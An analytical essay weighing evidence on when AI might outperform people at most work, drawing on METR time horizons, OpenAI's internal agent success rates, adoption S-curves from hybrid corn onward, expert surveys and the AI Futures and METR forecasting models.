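METR doesn't regard this finding as a limit on what AI can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The finding is best read as a correction to benchmark scores from 2025, which could be smaller for today's models.

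Tests on newer models still find a gap. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65 percent of the available points. This isn't the share of tasks they completed, since an article that meets two thirds of the requirements isn't ready to publish.

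A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that these two newer models also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, although they had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This suggests that a record score on the index isn't evidence that AI can replace Epoch's employees, though eleven tasks at one small organization can't represent office work in general.

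AI did even worse at conducting whole research projects. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested agents by giving them the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and six days. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after weak tests, and they stopped with more than half of the budget for AI use unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so two rejections are only suggestive evidence.

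### Inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe how well agents do real work for their own staff, which benchmarks only imitate. OpenAI published such figures in November 2026. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents working alone succeeded 23 percent of the time in March and 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

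The average hides large differences between types of work. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds two types to the three that OpenAI highlights:

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
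| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

So even within one profession at one company, AI is probably close to overtaking people on some tasks and far from it on others. The figures don't show which tasks AI already does better than people, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its researchers would have succeeded in the same time.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the improvement since March. Suppose agents do only two kinds of work, monitoring and writing code to run models, and their success rates stay at 79 and 25 percent. If monitoring rises from a fifth to four fifths of the work, the overall success rate rises from 36 to 68 percent without any improvement in AI.

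The bias could also make the agents look worse, because researchers who come to trust them may give them harder work. In September OpenAI wrote that its staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length removes only some of this effect, because one four-hour task can be much harder than another.

OpenAI also uses AI to judge whether a task succeeded, and it leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This could raise the reported success rate if failures are harder to recognize than successes. The misjudged freelance projects are a reason to be cautious about AI's judgments, though it is easier to tell whether a training run started than whether a client would like a ring.

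An agent that fails half the time can still be more useful than a colleague, because a researcher can start several agents and discard the failures. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the company's newest model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This is expensive, however. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, or $600,000 over 250 working days.

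### Naam's 16 minutes

An unsupervised agent needs a higher success rate than 46 percent. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the longest task an agent can complete 80 percent of the time at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Google's figure comes from the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates to 13 October 2026.

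The benchmark extrapolations that Naam criticizes are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Naam concludes that forecasts based on them greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

OpenAI's headline success rates allow a rough check with METR's formula, in which b is the fall in the logarithm of the odds of success for each doubling of task length. Take the geometric middle of each group, about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, as the typical length. The middle of the second group is exactly one doubling above the first, so

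b = ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.35/0.65) = 0.46

The odds at 80 percent success are 4 to 1. Reaching those odds takes (ln 4 − ln(0.46/0.54)) / 0.46 ≈ 3.4 halvings of the shorter length, which gives 16 minutes.

That matches Naam's figure, but partly by chance. Naam first raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for requests that were ambiguous or impossible and for faults in the agents' tools, whereas this calculation uses the rates as OpenAI reported them. The answer also changes a great deal with small changes in the inputs:

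| Assumption | Length at 80 percent success |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's rates as reported | 16 minutes |
| Rate for 4–8 hours is 30%, not 35% | 36 minutes |
| Rate for 4–8 hours is 40%, not 35% | 2 minutes |
| Nobody could have done 10% of the tasks | 26 minutes |
| Nobody could have done 20% of the tasks | 44 minutes |

The last two rows leave out the impossible tasks, which raises the success rate on the rest. The figure of sixteen minutes is therefore too precise, but the length is less than an hour under all of these assumptions.

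The benchmark figures in this comparison are less certain. Naam's nine hours is an estimate based on AI's score on a capabilities index. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80 percent time horizon of four hours, which is 15 rather than 33 times as long as 16 minutes. ErnestScribbler calculated that METR's four-hour figure could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings have a consistent error.

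The gap may also depend on whose time is being estimated. OpenAI's own specialists may be up to ten times faster than the outsiders METR times. If OpenAI's estimates assume those specialists, a task estimated at 16 minutes could take METR's outsiders as long as 160 minutes, and most of the gap would disappear. OpenAI describes its figures only as estimates of the time a human would take, so the size of this correction is unknown.

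Naam makes a second claim, that the gap is widening because the real-world length at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The same calculation with OpenAI's rates for March and October gives some support:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Length at 80 percent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Length at 50 percent success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |

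The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time hardly grew, while the length they could complete 50 percent of the time doubled about every five months, close to the pace METR has measured since 2023. The growth rates differ because success now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. The agents became much better at long tasks but, on this estimate, only slightly more reliable at short ones. The March figure for 80 percent is a long extrapolation from success rates of 23 and 13 percent, so the growth at 80 percent is less certain than the growth at 50 percent.

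In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania uses Naam's argument against people who extrapolate METR's chart and the capabilities index to very short timelines. METR (2026) had already conceded part of the point in January, noting that because none of its tasks involves going back and forth with a person, a three-year time horizon wouldn't show whether AI could do a three-year job with a manager's usual feedback or with no help at all.

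Naam's figures affect the argument from the steep part of the curve mainly by correcting the estimate of AI's present position. Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. At one doubling every five months, AI would close that gap in just over two years, well within the five years that "soon" allows. At the slow pace of the 80 percent estimate, closing it would take about eight to ten years, which is too long to count as "soon".

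### Physical work

None of these tests covers lifting, cleaning, cooking or repairing. Google DeepMind's own tests of the robotics models it released in July 2026 show how uneven robots' abilities are. According to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a robot arm with a simple two-fingered gripper inserted a part precisely in 89.6 percent of attempts, while a robot with a humanlike hand succeeded with a ziplock bag in only 40 percent. The average success rate across five tasks for such hands was in the mid-forties percent.

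DeepMind says that work with multi-fingered hands is still challenging and that its robots need to get faster. Its success rates cover only a few chosen tasks and include no human comparison, but adults rarely need a second attempt to close a bag. Driving is the big exception. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has reported that they have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers on the same roads.

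No official statistic measures how much paid work is physical, but the share can be estimated from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of occupations. In May 2023, about 66 million of 152 million employees (44 percent) worked in food service, transport, production, construction, repair, cleaning, farming, personal care, protective services or healthcare support. These jobs pay less than average, so they account for only about 30 percent of wages.

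These workers also do some tasks that aren't physical, such as filling in forms, while nurses, dentists and shop assistants in the other occupations do many that are. Suppose that physical tasks take up 80 percent of working time in the first group and 15 percent in the second. They then make up

0.44 × 0.80 + 0.56 × 0.15 = 0.44

or 44 percent of all work, and about 35 percent when weighted by wages. The percentages of working time are guesses. With 60 and 10 percent, the physical share of work is 32 percent, and with 90 and 30 percent it is 56 percent.

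Physical work makes it harder for AI that works only on computers to outperform people at most tasks. If 44 percent of work is physical and people stay better at all of it, AI has to outperform them at 89 percent of the rest to lead in more than half of all work. Weighting by wages lowers that figure to 76 percent. If 56 percent of work is physical, even an AI that beat people at every other task would lead in less than half of all work without better robots.

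## What adoption figures show

Adoption figures measure how many people and companies use AI, not how well it performs. These counts usually follow an S-curve because the number of possible users is limited. Economists developed much of the theory by studying how farmers adopted hybrid corn.

### Hybrid corn

American farmers began switching to hybrid corn in the 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Griliches fitted a logistic curve to its share of the corn acreage in each of 31 states. Seed supplies could grow exponentially at first, but the amount of land farmers could plant limited sales. Each state's curve had its own speed, ceiling and start date, which Griliches defined as the date when hybrids reached a tenth of the ceiling.

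| State | Start | Years from 12 to 88 percent of the ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4 | 100% |
| Texas | 1944 | 7 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 9 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8 | 80% |

In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) attributed much of the difference to profit. Seed companies went first to the areas with the most corn. Breeders had to develop separate varieties for the South, and good ones appeared there only in the mid-1940s. Farmers switched fastest where yields were high and cornfields large, because they gained the most there. The ceiling on adoption was low where many farmers would have gained nothing or lost money by switching.

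Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn almost everywhere. The seed had about the same advantage in Georgia as in Iowa, but it took twice as long to spread in Georgia once it was available. An adoption curve depends on buyers' circumstances as well as the product's performance. Griliches also warned that the ceilings on adoption weren't permanent, since better hybrids would change them.

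### Independent buyers and imitators

The marketing scholar Frank Bass offered an explanation of why sales of a new product speed up at first. In the model of *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), some people buy independently and others imitate earlier buyers:

growth per year = (p + q · F) · (1 − F)

F is the share of eventual buyers who already have the product, p is the strength of independent buying, and q is the strength of imitation. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, sales start at 2 percent of the eventual market per year. When half the market has bought, 22 percent of the remaining half buy per year, which is 11 percent of the whole market. When 90 percent have bought, sales are down to 3.8 percent of the whole market per year. If p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic growth rule. Bass tested the model on past sales of eleven durable consumer products, and it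 predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well.

The equation has no term for improvement in the product. Sales of a product that never improves can follow the whole S-curve, so a steep early rise in AI use is no evidence that AI's capabilities will grow.

Capability doesn't guarantee adoption either. Reasoning models were much more capable than their predecessors, yet almost a year after they became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day, according to AI as Normal Technology.

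### How many people and firms use AI

Survey estimates of how many American firms use AI vary widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the share at 18 percent, or 32 percent when larger employers count for more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a survey of individuals, while Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* uses spending records from the financial company's customers. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, draws on a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries.

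| American figures from around the end of 2025 | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Firms, in any business function (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| People using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Businesses on Ramp | 46.6% |
| Firms whose executives report any AI technology | 78% |

The executives' figure can rise by little more than a quarter before it reaches 100 percent, while the first figure could rise more than fivefold. Whether AI looks close to its ceiling therefore depends on who is surveyed and what counts as use. The Census Bureau's figure was below 10 percent until November 2025, when the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function instead of "in producing goods or services", so part of the apparent jump comes from the new question.

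Around that time, several surveys suggested that adoption was levelling off. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* cites one in which 12.1 percent of working-age adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2024 and 12.6 percent did a year later. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* quotes Altman calling the spread of AI "surprisingly slow" and concludes that adoption has plateaued.

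The Census figure for firms rose from 17.7 percent in January 2026 to 21.7 percent in July, according to an analysis reported by Poets&Quants for Undergrads. This was close to the 22 percent that firms surveyed for the working paper had expected within six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' forecast for the first half of 2025 had also been about right. Firms' forecasts seem to be a better guide to the next six months than a curve fitted to a few surveys.

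If every firm will eventually use AI, the rise from January to July implies a logistic growth rate of about 0.5 a year, and half of American firms would use AI by early 2029. Hybrid corn spread at that rate in Georgia and twice as fast in Iowa. But a ceiling of 40 percent of firms fits the January and July figures equally well, and in that case the inflection point was in spring 2026.

As with corn, the national figure averages over large differences between states. LendingTree found that 33.5 percent of businesses in Delaware used AI, compared with 9.3 percent in Vermont. A single survey can't show whether Vermont started later, is moving more slowly or has a lower ceiling.

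### How much they use it

In some groups, the share of businesses using AI at all appears close to its ceiling. In Goldman Sachs surveys of small-business owners who graduated from its training programme, the share using AI rose from 56 percent in 2024 to 77 percent in 2025 and 86 percent in 2026, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). If the surveys were a year apart, a logistic curve through these three figures levels off at about 90 percent. However, three points are the minimum needed to fit such a curve, so there are no more data to test it against, and the graduates may be keener on new tools than other owners. The US Chamber of Commerce puts use among all small businesses at 66 percent, up from 23 percent in 2023, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026).

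Deeper use is much rarer. Only 15 percent of the Goldman Sachs graduates have fully integrated AI into their core operations, as The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports, and only 18 percent of those who use AI use agents. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes another survey, in which half of small-business workers used AI but only 6 percent of those users, or about 3 percent of all the workers, automated whole workflows with little human involvement. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and 28 percent never used it.

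By the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were using AI to write about a third of new software functions, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

Calling the use of agents "early" assumes that adoption has a high ceiling. The 3 percent who automate workflows could be the first of many, or they could already be most of the people who would find it worthwhile with current AI. Better agents would raise that ceiling, as better hybrids could raise the ceiling for corn. A forecast of deep adoption therefore needs a separate forecast of how capable AI will become.

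### Decades or years

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy slowly, as electricity did, even if its capabilities advance quickly. Companies first have to turn a model into a reliable product. People then have to learn to use it, and organizations, laws and business models have to change. Better models do little to speed up these last steps. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* gives the standard precedent: electric dynamos had no visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station.

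The essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people confuse access with use. In slides of the same title, Narayanan notes that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million.

The AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid AI progress, disagrees. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users, not cautious institutions such as hospitals, determine the speed of adoption. It cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of lawyers using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The paper also argues that AI fits easily into existing work because people can consult it much as they would an assistant, and that AI could speed its own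 adoption, for example by helping companies through the bureaucracy that delays it. It adds that hours of use may be a poor measure of AI's importance, since one short session can settle a major decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such surveys combine very different uses. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

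The two sides are describing different adoption curves. Individuals took up generative AI faster than they had taken up personal computers, although a computer cost far more to try. Firms are adopting it about as fast as farmers in Georgia adopted hybrid corn, and hardly anyone has yet handed over whole workflows. The AI Futures Project's best point is that explosive progress would need only a few adopters, since AI companies can use their own models to do research without waiting for hospitals to adopt them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) grants that a discontinuity such as AI improving itself could overturn the framework. But in a July 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the economic changes to take decades.

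Even if that is right, it doesn't support the mirror argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast doesn't depend on capabilities levelling off. AI could outperform people at most tasks by 2031 while most offices still use it to draft emails.

### Output and jobs

Effects on output are closer to the question than user counts are. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. These are the combined effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

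| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review the code and manage releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage that depends equally on both, this gives

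output = (½ · X⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H is human effort, both relative to their earlier levels. If H stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent.

More new apps are being released, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces in the study. The new apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use, and its only measures of quality are indirect ones, ratings and downloads.

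If AI outperformed people at reviewing and releasing software as well as writing it, companies could remove most of this bottleneck. They haven't, which is some evidence that people are still better at those stages, though companies may also require human review because of concerns about trust or liability.

Employment figures are harder to interpret. If a country's call centres cut jobs after chatbots arrive, the work may have moved abroad. Even if chatbots caused all the cuts, they are not necessarily better at the work than the people they replaced, since companies may have chosen them to save money.

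Jobs can survive in a field where AI is better than people, because the law requires a person or because lower prices bring in more customers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would obviously outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. Narayanan's slides show a projection that employment of radiologists will grow for decades. Narayanan doubts that the reason is anything radiologists demonstrably do better than AI.

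In *Firm Data on AI*, more than 90 percent of firms said that AI had not changed their employment between 2023 and 2025, and 89 percent saw no effect on productivity. This is evidence against any claim that AI had taken over most work by then, but it is weak evidence about what AI could do, because many of these firms barely used it. Customers choosing AI over a person at the same price would be much better evidence that AI outperforms people, but none of these surveys covered that.

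## What experts and forecasting models predict

AI researchers disagree by decades about when AI will outperform people, and their answers can also differ by decades when nearly the same question is asked in a different way. In the clearest example, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers had all published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

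Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another 774 when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups had to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore roles such as jury service, where being human matters in itself. Each person's answers paired three dates with the probability that machines could do this by then. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

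| Machines are better and cheaper at | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that machines would take over especially late. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of obstacles.

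A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For the question about tasks, the first method put the 50 percent date 17 years away and the second 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

All these dates are for when AI outperforms people at every task, including physical ones. It would do so at most tasks sooner, but Grace and colleagues didn't ask how much sooner.

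### Newer surveys

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) introduces a standing group that the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and members of the public.

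In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier.

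The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that included, the chance is 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050, and 50 percent by around 2057.

That is ten years later than the date for every task in the 2023 survey, although the panel's definition leaves out physical work. The later date doesn't show that experts have become more sceptical, because the two surveys asked different people, and the panel has to recognize AGI as well as live to see it. Asking the same people the same question again is a better test of whether views have changed. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts slightly raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Superforecasters raised theirs by twice as much.

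The panel also forecast METR's time horizons. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours required 2.4 doublings. Even at the seven-month doubling time METR had measured since 2019, AI would reach eight hours in September 2027. The median forecast therefore implied that growth would slow to less than half its long-run pace.

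That slowdown had not begun. The median expert predicted a record of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours when the survey closed in May. Naam later gave a figure of four hours for the same model.

### The AI Futures Project's model

Forecasters who distrust surveys can build models, which at least make their assumptions visible. Models also use far more information than Lindy's law, which needs only a trend's age. The best-known one, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes, has three stages:

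1. **Coding.** The forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend until AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. They call such a system an automated coder.
2. **Research taste.** This is skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. AI that writes all the code speeds up experiments, and the forecasters estimate how long it then takes AI to match the best human researcher's taste.
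3. **Self-improvement.** AI researchers build better AI researchers until they approach the limits of intelligence, or until a shortage of computing for experiments slows them down.

In the first stage, the forecasters extend a straight-line trend, adjusting it downwards for possible shortages of chips, money and electricity, and upwards for the help AI gives to its own developers. They then run the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

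In the model, the share of coding that AI can do follows a logistic curve, a type of S-curve, with a default ceiling of 105 percent. The ceiling is above 100 percent only so that the curve reaches full automation instead of approaching it forever. Growth also levels off at the end of the third stage, but far above human level.

The predicted date depends most on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Suppose the time horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, the next doubling takes five months, and an automated coder needs a time horizon of 125 working years of 2,000 hours each. The time horizon would then have to double almost 14 times.

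| Each doubling takes | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 3.2 years | Summer 2029 |
| As long as the last | 5.8 years | Early 2032 |
| 10% more time than the last | 11.6 years | End of 2037 |

Changing the corresponding setting in the full model can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR's time horizons fit several of these shapes about equally well, so they can't show which setting is right.

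The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had, mainly because the forecasters changed how they modelled AI's help with research. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a median of mid-2032, with a 10 percent chance of a date after 2085. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, then moved his median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

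The largest recent change in forecasts followed METR's investigation at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's findings that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, made less than three months earlier, the chance of this was less than 4 percent. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. Overall, they think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress.

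A forecast made this way depends on a small, extreme group of simulations and on one uncertain number, 1.7. That number comes from METR's estimate that progress has doubled and that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If AI caused only 44 percent, as in Tadepalli's analysis, the same calculation gives about 1.4. Lifland and colleagues also tried simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but several also used Anthropic's data.

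### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR built the simpler model in February 2026 because the AI Futures model has 33 adjustable numbers and is very sensitive to time horizons. Kwa's has eight and doesn't use time horizons at all. It adds automation to the growth equation for algorithms:

growth rate of S = R / S^β

R = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ

f = σ(v · ln(C · S / E))

S is the efficiency of algorithms, C is computing, L is the number of human researchers and R is the amount of research. AI can do a share f of research tasks. It can do half of them when C · S reaches E, and v determines how quickly further improvement leads to more automation. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing contribute to research, and β sets how fast ideas get harder to find.

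Dividing L by 1 − f represents people moving to the tasks AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, all the researchers can work on the other half and finish it twice as fast. Kwa assumes that no amount of AI work can make up for a missing human task, so people remain the bottleneck.

A hand calculation roughly reproduces the date. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do 37.5 percent of research tasks in January 2026, and 1/v is 2.85. To reach 99 percent, C · S (computing times algorithmic efficiency) must then grow about two-million-fold. Algorithms initially improve fivefold a year and computing grows 2.6-fold, so C · S grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, AI reaches 99 percent after 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. The full model's median is later, in 2032, because computing grows more slowly after 2029 and ideas get harder to find.

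Automation follows an S-curve here too, with a ceiling of 100 percent that AI never quite reaches. But the flat top of this curve is where research speeds up most. From the third equation,

1 / (1 − f) = 1 + (C · S / E)^v

so the multiplier on human labour has no ceiling. It is 2 when AI does half the tasks, 100 at 99 percent and 1,000 at 99.9 percent. Someone watching only the share of automated tasks would see progress almost stop between the last two.

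Kwa left accelerating time horizons and full automation out of the model to be conservative. The date is most sensitive to v and β. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, delays the median to 2034. Kwa thinks any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. Because the model assumes no wall, it can't refute the mirror argument, which predicts one. The inputs are educated guesses, and Kwa thinks the model probably can't be tested against past data because AI automated so little research before 2025. Even if the date is right, it applies to AI research, not to most paid work.

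### How dated forecasts have turned out

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, made two unusually clear predictions in September 2025. The table compares them with other forecasts whose results are already known.

| Forecast | Made | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models work alone for full days by mid-2026 (Schrittwieser) | September 2025 | Right at 50% success on METR's tasks, wrong at 80% |
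| A model matches experts across many industries by the end of 2026 (Schrittwieser) | September 2025 | Right on GDPval, wrong on the Remote Labor Index |
| AI passed the midpoint of its S-curve in June 2025 (the Wharton School paper's single-curve fit) | February 2026 | Wrong within about three months |
| Even odds within 27 years that AI can solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis after three years |

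Whether Schrittwieser was right depends on the type of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check are around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected them to be about four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, however, time horizons are only a half to a third as long as on METR's. A model that can work alone for days on one project can therefore fail at an afternoon's work on another.

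The researchers in the 2023 survey badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but they have not always been too cautious. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks that also appeared in their 2016 survey, and the expected date had moved later for 15 of them.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most famous scenario, is harder to score for accuracy. It describes in detail how AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year, while their median dates were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so somewhat slower progress would not prove them wrong.

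In 2026, Lifland and colleagues graded their scenario's predictions and gave them an overall score of about 65 percent. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that this score depended mostly on benchmarks and data centres, while AI's boost to research was only 17 percent of the predicted amount. AI companies' revenue was at 80 percent of the prediction and later overtook it. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. AI had improved in the meantime, but such a large change in the estimate also suggests that nobody can measure this effect well.

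The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen from GPT-5's 150 to 174 since that model's disappointing launch in August 2025. Some people took the launch as a sign that predictions of rapid progress had failed. Lovely's *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, as saying that the idea of imminent AGI had effectively been proved wrong. The higher scores don't show that AGI is imminent, but the disappointing launch was a poor reason to rule it out.

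After GPT-5's launch, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that departed from the existing trend. That forecast has a year left to run. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considered Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 unlikely to come true, and that prediction has only a few months left.

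### The range of opinion in late 2026

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback and sits on OpenAI's board, is among the most alarmed experts. In November 2026 he said, in a personal capacity, that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this view an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. His warning is about a possibility, so someone could agree with it and still think that AI will probably take many more years to outperform people at most tasks.

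The alarm comes from the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees that forecasts should move to earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

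Others interpret the new evidence differently. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress. It also reports that OpenAI published richer data than Anthropic allowed METR to release. Naam expects longer timelines because AI completes much shorter tasks at work than on benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues think growth could continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, but that current methods could equally well reach their limits by then.

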